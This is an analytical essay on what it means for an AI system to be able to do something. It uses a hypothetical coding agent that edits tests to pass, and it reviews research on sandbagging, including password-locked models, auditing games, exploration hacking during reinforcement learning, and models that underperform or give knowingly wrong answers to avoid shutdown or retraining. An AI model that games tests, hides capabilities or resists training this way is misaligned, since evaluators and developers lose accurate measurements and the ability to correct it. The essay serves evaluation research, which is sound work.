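Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice receives a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob is good at working out how Alice reasons. If she shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high.

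| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Once Alice has seen a low card, showing it costs her nothing, so an agent that chose one action at a time would show it. But she would do better to commit before the deal to keeping her card hidden. Under updateless decision theory, she should keep to that policy even though it costs her 25 cents this time.

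The theory also handles Newcomb's problem well, but it requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every situation that might come up, and a realistic agent keeps thinking of new possibilities. It still needs logical counterfactuals, because an agent that can prove which policy it will adopt has to consider what would have happened under the others.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer could run exactly. The original AIXI treats its own actions as coming from outside the world it is learning about. Wyeth and Hutter's version predicts its actions and observations together, as one sequence. They prove that if an adversary chooses the actions, this version can fail to learn a trivial environment in which each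 observation repeats the agent's last action. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to one fixes this for deterministic environments. They don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce the sequences that cause this failure.

They prefer a version that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions even about programs that consult it. The agent can then reason about a world containing agents like itself, although it still needs unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also develops agents that predict their own behaviour and treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. To compare actions by conditioning on them, such an agent must give each one a nonzero probability.

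*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that read each other's code and try to prove how the other will act. It settles several open problems from earlier work, refutes one published example, and gives every result in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. One of its programs cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. When that program meets its own copy, the statement it tries to prove is true only if its proof search succeeds, much as in the five-and-ten problem. These results establish what given programs will do, whereas a theory of logical counterfactuals would specify what a program should suppose about the actions it won't take.

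Someone judging an agent from outside is in an easier position. As Demski and Garrabrant note, describing a decision problem separates the agent from the rest of the world, so we can imagine putting a different agent in its place. A developer can actually do this by replacing one of an agent's commands with another and seeing what happens. The method becomes unreliable only when something else, such as a copy of the agent or a monitor that predicts it, would have behaved differently if the agent had been different.

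### What the coding agent's decision settles

The coding agent decides what text to send to the scaffold. Some texts edit the tests, some change the software and some end the run with a report. Strictly, every possible change to the software is a separate option, as every aiming position is for the marksman. One of those changes would repair the fault, and the agent can send it, just as the person with two berries can eat the blueberry. But the agent cannot become certain that the software works merely by deciding to send a change, so its options include "attempt a repair" but not "repair the software".

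Applied strictly, standard decision theory assumes an ideal reasoner, who would deduce the right change from the code. It would therefore count the agent as able to choose a working repair, much as the simplest version of the modal account did. An evaluator should instead use the actual agent's uncertainty.

Stopping to report was an option in all 100 runs, because the agent started each run with the same information, and in two of them that information was enough for it to stop and report. If the scaffold had included a stop command that nobody had told the agent about, stopping would have been an objective option but not a subjective one.

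An attempt is worth 0.25 to the developer and an honest report 0.4, so regret is again 0.4 in each of the 90 runs where the agent edited the tests. The developer could learn whether an attempt would have done as well in those runs by ordering a repair in runs picked at random. Reporting would remain the best option, and regret would stay at 0.4, unless more than 40% of those repairs succeeded.

The agent's own estimates matter for blame. Suppose that in the eight runs where it attempted a repair, the agent was 60% confident of success and shared the developer's values. By its own estimate the attempt was worth 0.6, more than a report, so it chose rationally and its fault was overconfidence. Hedden similarly separates criticism of an agent's beliefs from criticism of what it does given those beliefs. Overconfidence about repairs would not excuse the 90 runs where it edited the tests, because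 an agent with the developer's values would know that editing them was worth nothing.

In the variant with a hidden monitor, the agent has the same subjective options as before, because it has the same information. It can still decide to send the command that edits the tests, and an evaluator can still criticise it for doing so, even though the edit will never go through.

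## Able but not trying: deliberate underperformance

Suppose a model answers every virology question wrongly and no prompt gets it to do better, although its weights contain the relevant facts. The four accounts differ on whether this model is able to answer correctly.

On the simplest conditional account, a model that deliberately underperforms is able to answer correctly, because it would succeed if it tried. If trying also has to be practically available, as Lehrer's candy case suggests, the model isn't able to. On the dispositional account, the model keeps the general ability, but something masks it. On the modal account, the model can answer correctly if we hold its knowledge fixed and leave its inclinations open, but not if we hold both fixed. On the decision-theoretic account, a correct answer is an option only if the model's own decision would settle whether it gives one. A model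 that knows the answer and decides to give a different one has that option, but not if training has given it a reflex that none of its decisions can override.

To accuse a system of deliberate underperformance is to claim that it had an ability and held it back in order to score low. If it lacked the ability, its low score was accurate. In the 90 runs where the coding agent edited the tests, it didn't use whatever skill at repairs it has. But it edited the tests in order to pass, so it was cheating rather than sandbagging.

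Anyone who claims that a model deliberately underperformed has to show both that the model has the general ability and that it could have tried at the time.

### Passwords and hidden skills

The standard definition of sandbagging comes from a 2024 paper by Teun van der Weij and colleagues. *AI Sandbagging w Inspect*, which describes an attempt to replicate their work, quotes it as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". The definition covers developers as well as AI systems, since a company might also gain from understating what its product can do. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models of the time could be prompted to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests.

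Researchers have trained models to reveal a skill only when the prompt contains a password. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes a related 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Further training largely restored the hidden skills.

A model that does well with the password and badly without it must have the skill, so researchers can use it to check whether a detection method gives the right verdict. It is less clear that the model underperforms deliberately. It may have only the kind of reflex described above, with no goal that a low score would serve. Researchers can therefore learn more from experiments on password-locked models about finding hidden abilities than about catching a system that chooses to hide them.

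### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues), which the UK AI Security Institute and partners published in December 2025, tested whether outsiders could pick out locked models. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging.

Two of the five models were trained to underperform deliberately. The red team built both from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and trained them to imitate one with 8 billion. The first, Cedar, did so on a wide range of tasks unless its prompt began with an unusual string of tokens. The second, Oak, did so only on hacking puzzles, and only when the list of available tools had four-space indentation. With two-space indentation, it used its full ability. The other three models weren't trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as piling up double negatives,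 to attract suspicion. The last, Yew, was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing.

The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and running probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The probes had flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team did not trust them. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly.

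The blue team suspected Yew partly because it expected a model of that apparent size to do better. The team was guessing at what each model could do and could not use the transcripts to correct its guess. Cedar's mistakes looked like a weak model's because Cedar had learned to reproduce a weak model's outputs. The blue team did much better in an earlier practice game, where the red team had trained its sandbaggers on the outputs of models told to underperform. It caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and wrongly accused none of the honest models.

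### Training the skill back

Evaluators have two main ways to retrain a model to bring out a hidden skill. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model correct answers and adjust its weights to make such answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Fine-tuning worked very well on the locked models. Taylor and colleagues trained each one repeatedly on a single correct demonstration of a task, which fully restored Cedar's performance. The same training would have exposed Oak too, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking puzzles.

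The honest models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 percentage points on a hard science test. At noughts and crosses, most models became almost unbeatable after one demonstration, because the opponent always replied the same way and the model could replay the moves it had seen. Oak's score on the hacking puzzles rose by about 35 points, but its password raised the score by only 13, so much of the gain probably had nothing to do with the lock. An evaluator who attributed the whole gain to hidden ability would have considerably overestimated how much Oak was hiding.

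The best method for recovering the hidden capability also depends on what makes the model underperform. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several methods. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 16.5% on a general knowledge test when prompted to underperform. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the score only to 20%, while a light form of fine-tuning raised it to 74%. The researchers' own method adjusts only the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) whose links to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms. It reached 77%, and its results varied much less between training runs.

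In the auditing games, fine-tuning had worked and prompting had been unreliable, but the ranking was different on one password-locked Mistral model. Five examples in the prompt brought its score to 58%, the attention-head method to 52%, and full fine-tuning to only 28%. An evaluator who tries one method and sees no improvement therefore has only weak evidence that the model can't do better.

Fine-tuning also needs correct answers, which may be hard to find once a model can answer questions its supervisors can't. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* describes an experiment that combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. When a very weak supervisor guided the training, the share of hidden capability recovered fell from 88 to 36% in mathematics and from 99 to 60% in science. In some runs, reinforcement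 learning partly undid the effect of the fine-tuning. The model learned to answer correctly during training but could still underperform afterwards. Training therefore has to be set up so that the model can't distinguish it from deployment.

How much a failed attempt proves depends on how often the method would have worked on a model that was hiding something. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding a skill. Suppose also that the method reveals a hidden skill 90% of the time and never raises the score of a model with nothing to hide. If the score doesn't rise, the chance that the model is hiding the skill becomes

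(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024, or about 2%.

If the method works 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 15%. Evaluators can estimate the success rate by testing the method on password-locked models, but Taylor and colleagues warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals or reasoning.

### Avoiding the actions that training would reward

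Reinforcement learning has a further weakness, because the model generates the attempts it then learns from. Jang and colleagues define exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during this training to influence the result. If the model never produces a good answer, the training has nothing to reinforce.

The mathematics is simplest for group relative policy optimisation, the method they used. The model answers the same question N times, and each answer gets a reward r. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

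advantage of an answer = (r − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

If every answer in the group gets the same reward, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. When answers are either right or wrong and a fraction p of them is right, the chance that a group of N answers contains at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

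The coding agent repairs the software in 2% of its runs. About 15% of groups of eight runs would contain a successful repair, so a developer who rewarded only genuine repairs would soon have some to reinforce. If the agent instead attempted a repair only once in a thousand runs, and still succeeded in a quarter of those attempts, only about one group in 500 would contain a success. Training could then run for a long time before there was a successful repair to reinforce.

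Jang and colleagues built models that resist in this way by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to underperform. One version tried to answer biology questions wrongly, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another picked the shortest option, and its accuracy stayed flat. The second version resisted better even though it followed its rule less often than the first (80% of the time, against 95%). It tended to pick the same option each time it answered a given question, so its answers to that question mostly earned the same reward.

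A third version wrote faulty code only when the task loaded a software library that safety evaluators commonly use. It normally passed about 65% of test cases, but only about 20% when the library was present. Reinforcement learning didn't raise the lower figure, and the model still did well on other coding tasks. Fine-tuning on good solutions from a smaller model restored its performance in about 100 steps, since exploration hacking fails against fine-tuning, where the evaluator supplies the good answers.

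A model that lacks the skill would probably have a flat training curve too. Jang and colleagues therefore offer two rough criteria, counting a skill as present only if the model often succeeds on a similar prompt or would succeed after a small change to its weights. The first criterion is close to the conditional account, since a different prompt may get the model to try. The second fits the dispositional account, but only if the change is too small to teach the skill.

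### Holding back without instructions

All of these models underperformed because researchers had trained or told them to. There is less evidence that models do this on their own. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Alexander Meinke and colleagues in which models deliberately underperformed in contrived situations without being explicitly told to.

Jang and colleagues looked for exploration hacking in models from the leading companies. They told the models that they were in training and that a high score on dangerous knowledge would lead to shutdown or retraining. When the prompt also supplied a strategy for underperforming, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 45. When given much less information, most models either answered honestly or withheld dangerous information for safety reasons. Some withheld it by knowingly giving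 wrong answers. Unlike open refusals, these answers mislead an evaluator, even though the motive may have been good.

In another test, 12 models could learn about their training by reading files. Even with the least informative files, a model acting as judge classified 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking. Many models reasoned about their training without underperforming. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models given programming tasks stated an intention to underperform and then wrote correct code. A stated intention to fail is therefore not enough to show that a model underperformed, because it may still use its ability.

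AI companies now check for sandbagging before releasing a model. According to the reference page *Sandbagging*, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy. In 597 of them, a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals answered biology questions. That training makes it less likely that ordinary refusals, rather than sandbagging, lowered the scores. But a grader that reads transcripts can detect sandbagging only if it leaves signs in them, and Cedar's transcripts showed nothing suspicious.

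Reading a model's reasoning may also fail to show whether it is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that, by the end of one stage of reinforcement learning, an experimental model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how it was being tested that researchers could not easily tell whether it believed it was in an evaluation. One example comes from a sandbagging test that gave the model no goal.

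A model's beliefs about a test can strongly affect whether it underperforms. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) told the model Kimi K2.6 to pursue a hidden goal and gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. A note said that evaluators would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions, and when it answered honestly, it had often dismissed the note as a trick. Training it on invented documents that made the note more credible raised the figure to 96%. Without the note, it never underperformed, before or after the training.

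The same team had earlier placed 13 open models in scenarios that gave them a reason to misbehave, and none showed signs of concealing its aims from evaluators. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment with Kimi shows that a model may also behave well because it doesn't believe in the consequences described in the test.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss sometimes use multiple-choice questions. A patient who remembers nothing should do about as well as someone guessing. The patient would have to recognise the right answers and avoid them to do much worse.

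On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. The probability of getting 10 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 10) = the sum, from k = 0 to 10, of C(100, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(100 − k) ≈ 0.00014,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions are right. That is about 1 in 7,300, so a model that scores 10 is almost certainly not guessing. Unusually, a score this low can be evidence of knowledge even if the model never once tried to answer correctly.

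Evaluators have to rule out other explanations first. If A is the right answer to only 10 of the 100 questions, a model that always answers A will score 10 without knowing anything. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. If a model's choice of letter is unrelated to which letter is right, its expected score lies between the share of questions with the rarest correct letter and the share with the most common one. Putting the options in random order makes both shares about 25%.

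Shuffling the answer options does not remove clues in the options themselves, such as their length. In O'Brien and colleagues' original biology test, the longest answer was right 46% of the time. If the other three options were equally likely to be right, a model that always picked the shortest would be right 18% of the time. It would score 10 or fewer out of 100 about once in 50 attempts, compared with once in 7,300 for random guessing, so such a low score would be far weaker evidence of hidden knowledge. A very low score does not prove intent either, since the user may have asked for wrong answers.

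The larger problem is that a model can underperform without avoiding the right answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models that were told to underperform on ten-option questions, where guessing gives 10%. Each model was tested in four subjects, with 500 questions per subject. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

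Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favouring answer letters in the middle of the list, choosing E 32% of the time and F 26%. On physics questions where E was correct, the instruction raised the model's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options to check whether the wording of the answers had caused this. Llama still chose E about half the time. It scored 72% on questions where the correct answer was at E and 4% where the correct answer was at A. Under Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, its choices depended too little on the content of the options to count as trying to give the correct answer or trying to avoid it. An evaluator could detect this kind of underperformance by looking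 for an uneven spread of letters, but not by looking for a score below chance.

The first study also included an instruction to pick the option least likely to be correct. The two models that had ignored the request to underperform scored far below chance in most subjects, with a low of 2.4%, so they could avoid right answers when told exactly how. Llama never fell below chance, even with this instruction.

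Larger models can fall below the floor without such a precise instruction. Gan and colleagues asked some of them to answer four-choice questions at a given percentage of their ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% when asked for 60%, and 1.2% when asked for 20%. In the second case it clearly knew the answers and got more of them wrong than it was asked to. A model with better control could aim for 40% without being noticed, so a score above the floor is not evidence that a model is doing its best.

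### Separating "cannot" from "will not"

The coding agent rarely repairs the software. It may lack the skill, it may have the skill but prefer the easier route of editing the tests, or it may be holding back because it believes a high score would lead to restrictions. Its developer can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time and counting genuine repairs.

| Change | If it lacks the skill | If it prefers the easier route | If it is holding back |
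|---|---|---|---|
| Block edits to the tests | Few repairs | Many more repairs | Few repairs |
| Remove every sign that a high score has consequences | Few repairs | Few repairs | Many more repairs |
| Fine-tune on one correct repair of a different fault | Improves about as much as a similar model known to lack the skill | Improves more than that model | Improves more than that model |

Only the second change tests for a motive, and it works only if the agent believes that the consequences are gone. Kimi's doubts about the note show how easily a model might not believe this. The third change can reveal a skill that the agent refuses to show under any conditions, but not why the agent wasn't using it.

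Suppose the agent repaired the software in 60 of 100 runs without any sign of consequences, in 2 of 100 with the signs present, and in 60 of 100 after the developer removed them. Its weights and the fault would be the same throughout, so it must have had the skill in every run, and the drop would be strong evidence of deliberate underperformance. An attempt at repair would then be worth at least 0.6 to the developer, more than the 0.4 for an honest report. In each run where the agent held back and left the software broken, its regret would be at least 0.6.

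If none of the three changes made a difference, the developer should conclude that the agent probably cannot repair the software. The developer's confidence should depend on how often the same checks had exposed skills that other models were known to be hiding.

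## Sampled actions: how probable an option must be

In 100 runs from the same starting point, the coding agent edited the tests 90 times, attempted a repair 8 times and reported failure twice. Its weights, instructions and the software were the same in every run, so the differences came from random draws. If reporting failure is an option because the agent did it in 2 of 100 runs, an action it takes once in a million runs may be an option too.

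The probabilities depend on settings in the scaffold. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable tokens more probable, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a cutoff, then discards the rest. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Suppose the agent's first token commits it to one of its three moves, and a temperature of 1 gives the frequencies above.

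| Sampling setting | Edit the tests | Attempt a repair | Report failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| Top-p with a cutoff of 0.9 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Editing the tests reaches the 0.9 cutoff by itself, so the sampler excludes the other two moves, even though the model's weights are unchanged. If the rule required the total probability to exceed 0.9, the sampler would keep attempted repairs, at about 8%. When an option is defined as an action with some chance of happening, whether the agent could have attempted a repair depends on this detail of the sampler.

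Harding and Sharadin treat the sampling procedure as a background condition, which an evaluator may vary when looking for a capability. To find out what a deployed system can do, they hold fixed whatever the developer controls and vary only what users can change, which is often just the prompt. The agent with the 0.9 cutoff might still report failure in response to a different prompt. The cutoff removes any improbable action, whatever its content, so a report would survive if the agent were more inclined to make it. If we leave the agent's inclinations open, as the modal account recommends, all three moves are still options.

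### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that random sampling does not give a language model choice or make it the author of its outputs. The argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express commitments. A liar can answer for a lie, but someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has nothing to answer for.
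2. An agent of this kind must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack both of the features in premise 2.

It follows that language models are not morally responsible for anything. Keshet illustrates the second premise with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's outputs, too, have meaning only because people interpret them. In Keshet's view, models that reason step by step are no different, because picking the most frequent or highest-scoring of several candidate answers is not weighing reasons.

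Keshet is right that randomness doesn't create choice, but it need not rule choice out. Adding a die to a thermostat would not make it an agent, and List's case for choice in machines does not rely on randomness. When an agent reasons before it acts, an early random draw may determine which idea it considers, and the action may then follow from that idea almost every time. A developer could test this by keeping the agent's reasoning up to the moment of action and resampling only what comes next. If the agent edited the tests in 99 of 100 continuations, its action would depend closely on its reasoning, even though chance had influenced that reasoning.

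The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, which Keshet defends against several objections. Treating a system as if it had beliefs may help us predict it, but Keshet denies that this makes the beliefs meaningful to the system. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, but Keshet replies that the right pattern of inputs and outputs does not show that the beliefs are meaningful to the system either. Keshet agrees with compatibilists that free will does not require indeterminism, but holds that models don't respond to reasons as reasons.

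Keshet's description of training doesn't adequately support that last claim. Keshet writes that training does not involve sampling from the model. This is true of the initial training on text but not of reinforcement learning, which can make a model's behaviour depend on what achieves a goal. That dependence doesn't show that anything is meaningful to the model, so Keshet could still be right about moral responsibility.

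Keshet's conclusion is compatible with the other accounts' use of option sets. Harding and Sharadin's test for trying does not require a will, and regret only compares the values of outcomes. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Judging a developer who chose the 0.9 cutoff requires knowing that the agent would otherwise sometimes have attempted a repair or reported failure.

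### A model that can output anything

Harding and Sharadin describe a uniform model, which picks every token at random. It could output a working repair for any program, yet it seems able to do almost nothing. They suggest that "can" also has a circumstantial reading, under which a model that has just produced a correct answer must have been able to produce it. That reading might matter when deciding where to deploy a model, but not when measuring its capabilities.

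The main reason the uniform model can't answer questions is that its output doesn't depend on the question, though its successes are also extremely rare. If we restricted its vocabulary to "yes" and "no", it would answer half of all yes-or-no questions correctly, far above the coding agent's 2% success rate at repairs, but it still couldn't answer questions in the relevant sense. It also fails the behavioural test for trying, because rewording a question is as likely to change its answer as changing the question's meaning.

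This suggests considering how an action's probability responds to reasons, as well as how high it is. Suppose the coding agent ordinarily reported failure only once in a million runs, but reported it in most runs when the developer said that an honest report was welcome. Reporting would be a good candidate for an option. An action that happened in half of all runs, whatever the instructions or the state of the software, would be a worse candidate.

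### The probability of being able

Even when an agent is trying, philosophers disagree about whether a lucky success shows that it was able to succeed. Some hold that ability requires control, so neither Kenny's hopeless darts player nor Susie can hit the bullseye, even on the rare throw that hits it. Others hold that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it. *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2023) defends the second view using the probabilities that people give to claims about ability.

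Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws, and she will throw a dart at 3 pm. It seems natural to say that she has a 0.1% chance of being able to hit the bullseye then. That chance would be 0 if ability required control, because we already know that she has no control over where the dart lands, and close to 100% if ability required only that a bullseye be possible.

People might be confusing the chance that Susie can hit the bullseye with the chance that she will. Mandelkern tests this with a basketball player, Ginger, who makes 10% of her free throws. There is a 20% chance that the coach will pick her to take the next one. The chance that she will score is therefore 2%, but the chance that she can score still seems to be 10%. Hindi and French speakers, whose languages mark the difference in the verb, agreed. In each case, the probability of being able to do something matches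 the probability of doing it if one tries, as the conditional account predicts.

Mandelkern applies the same idea to Kenny's cards. If Alice is about to draw a card at random, there is a 50% chance that she can draw a red one. We hesitate to say that she can draw a red card because we don't know whether it is true, not because it is false.

The evidence consists of Mandelkern's own intuitions, a few informants and informal polling. One case is also a problem for the more flexible conditional account, which says an agent can do something if any available action would achieve it. Ann can draw a card from either of two shuffled decks. The chance that she can draw a club seems to be 1/4, but the account implies 1 − (3/4)² = 7/16, the chance that at least one deck would yield a club. Mandelkern suspects that people misjudge complicated conditionals. The claim also covers only specific abilities,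 and Mandelkern finds it plausible that general abilities require control.

The coding agent has a 2% chance of repairing the software on its next run, but a 25% chance of being able to repair it. Suppose we counted "repair the software" as an option in the 25% of runs where an attempt would succeed. The best alternative would be worth 1 in those runs and 0.4 in the others, or 0.55 on average. Regret for editing the tests would rise from 0.4 to 0.55. The extra 0.15 is the value of knowing in advance whether an attempt would work, which the agent did not know. An option set for judging the agent's decision should therefore leave out guaranteed repairs, even if Mandelkern is right about the word "able".

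### One success in many attempts

Engineers often measure what a model can do by giving it several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each succeeds with probability p.

With a 2% success rate, the coding agent has an 18% chance of repairing the software at least once in 10 runs and an 87% chance in 100. Researchers who have recorded n attempts, of which c succeeded, usually estimate pass@k as

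1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For 2 successes in 100 runs, this gives 19% at k = 10. At k = 100 it gives 100%, because the record already contains a success, even though a fresh set of 100 runs might contain none.

Pass@k is a useful measure when someone can recognise a success. A developer with a second set of tests, hidden from the agent, could run the agent 100 times and keep a repair that passed them. Together, the agent, the repeated runs and the hidden tests would repair this fault 87% of the time. Without reliable tests, the developer would have no easy way to find a successful repair among the 100 results. Someone who runs the agent only once has a 2% chance of getting a repair.

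Much of the dispute about pass@k concerns reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Yue and colleagues. In that study, this training improved a model's success on a single attempt, but the original model caught up and then did better when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues proposed that the correct solutions were already in the original model and that training only made them more frequent.

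*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with a small experiment on 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered incorrectly with greedy decoding before training but correctly afterward. When its answers were sampled instead, the original model had an average success rate of 23.5% on one attempt and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts.

*The Flexibility Trap* (2026) uses pass@k because reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts training as extending a model's capacity only if the model can then solve problems it could not solve before in the same large number of attempts. A rare success therefore matters to someone planning further training, even if nobody could rely on it in use.

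The main objection is that pass@k rewards guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, point out that it approaches 100% as k grows for any success rate above zero. In one of their sets of mathematics problems, the test questions had only 30 different answers, and the model reached 100% with 8,192 attempts before they applied their own reinforcement learning. Someone guessing at random among 30 answers would have an 89% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, but even 32 guesses would succeed 66% of the time.

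Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 100, half of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.7%. On five unfamiliar kinds of problem, the original model solved 15% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1% in at least four-fifths. The best model trained by reinforcement learning solved 34% and 23% at the same thresholds, so training had clearly increased what the model could do reliably. Like Jaster's success rate, Cover@τ doesn't determine how much reliability is enough, but researchers have to state their threshold to use it.

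Wen and colleagues tried to exclude lucky answers directly. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, counts a correct answer only if a second model also approves the reasoning. On this measure, a model trained by reinforcement learning beat its original version at every k up to 1,024.

The judge's approval is weak evidence of good reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer correct. Three judges had accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals, and they accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered versions. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference, which is harder to excuse than treating a single wrong number as a slip. Two of the judges did become much stricter when the final answer was wrong. On average, CoT-Pass@k was 19.7 percentage points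 lower than pass@k for an older generation of models but only 4.1 points lower for a newer one, so the extra check now changes little.

Luck of this kind matters less for software repairs, because a random edit almost never fixes a program. A correct number between 1 and 30 might be a guess, but the coding agent's two successes are unlikely to be. A repair could still pass weak tests without fixing the fault, so the developer would need to inspect the two changes.

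### Rare actions at deployment scale

When an action is harmful, evaluators must consider much lower probabilities. An action that occurs on average once in a million runs has a 0.01% chance of appearing in a test of 100 runs and a 63% chance of appearing in a test of a million. A system that runs a billion times a day would take the action about a thousand times a day.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the training. With greedy decoding, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced harmful output for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

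To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the answers to correct for the change. This method, importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the models' weights instead, and estimated the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of their estimates for GPT-2, a small older model, were typically within a factor of about 16 of the right value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a daily problem from one that might never occur, though they tested only small models.

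An action can also be rare because few prompts lead to it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often randomly generated prompts trigger extreme behaviour such as endless repetition. It uses greedy decoding, so each prompt always gets the same response. An overall rate of one in a million could mean a tiny risk in every conversation, or one prompt in a million that triggers the action every time. Someone specifying the options in a particular conversation has to distinguish these cases, and the overall rate is not enough to do so.

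*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability of a bad response to each test prompt, then extrapolates from the ten highest values to predict the highest probability in a larger set. One comparison used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the test prompts, which may not hold once people start looking for weaknesses.

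OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which a new model writes fresh replies to real past conversations. The predicted rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages, so it would probably miss a one-in-a-million action.

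### Estimating the value of another policy

Knowing how often a system acts in a certain way does not tell us what would have happened if it had acted differently. Off-policy evaluation estimates this by using runs recorded under one policy to work out how well another would have done. The simplest version gives each run a weight and then takes an average:

estimated value = average of (new probability of the action ÷ recorded probability of the action) × value of the outcome.

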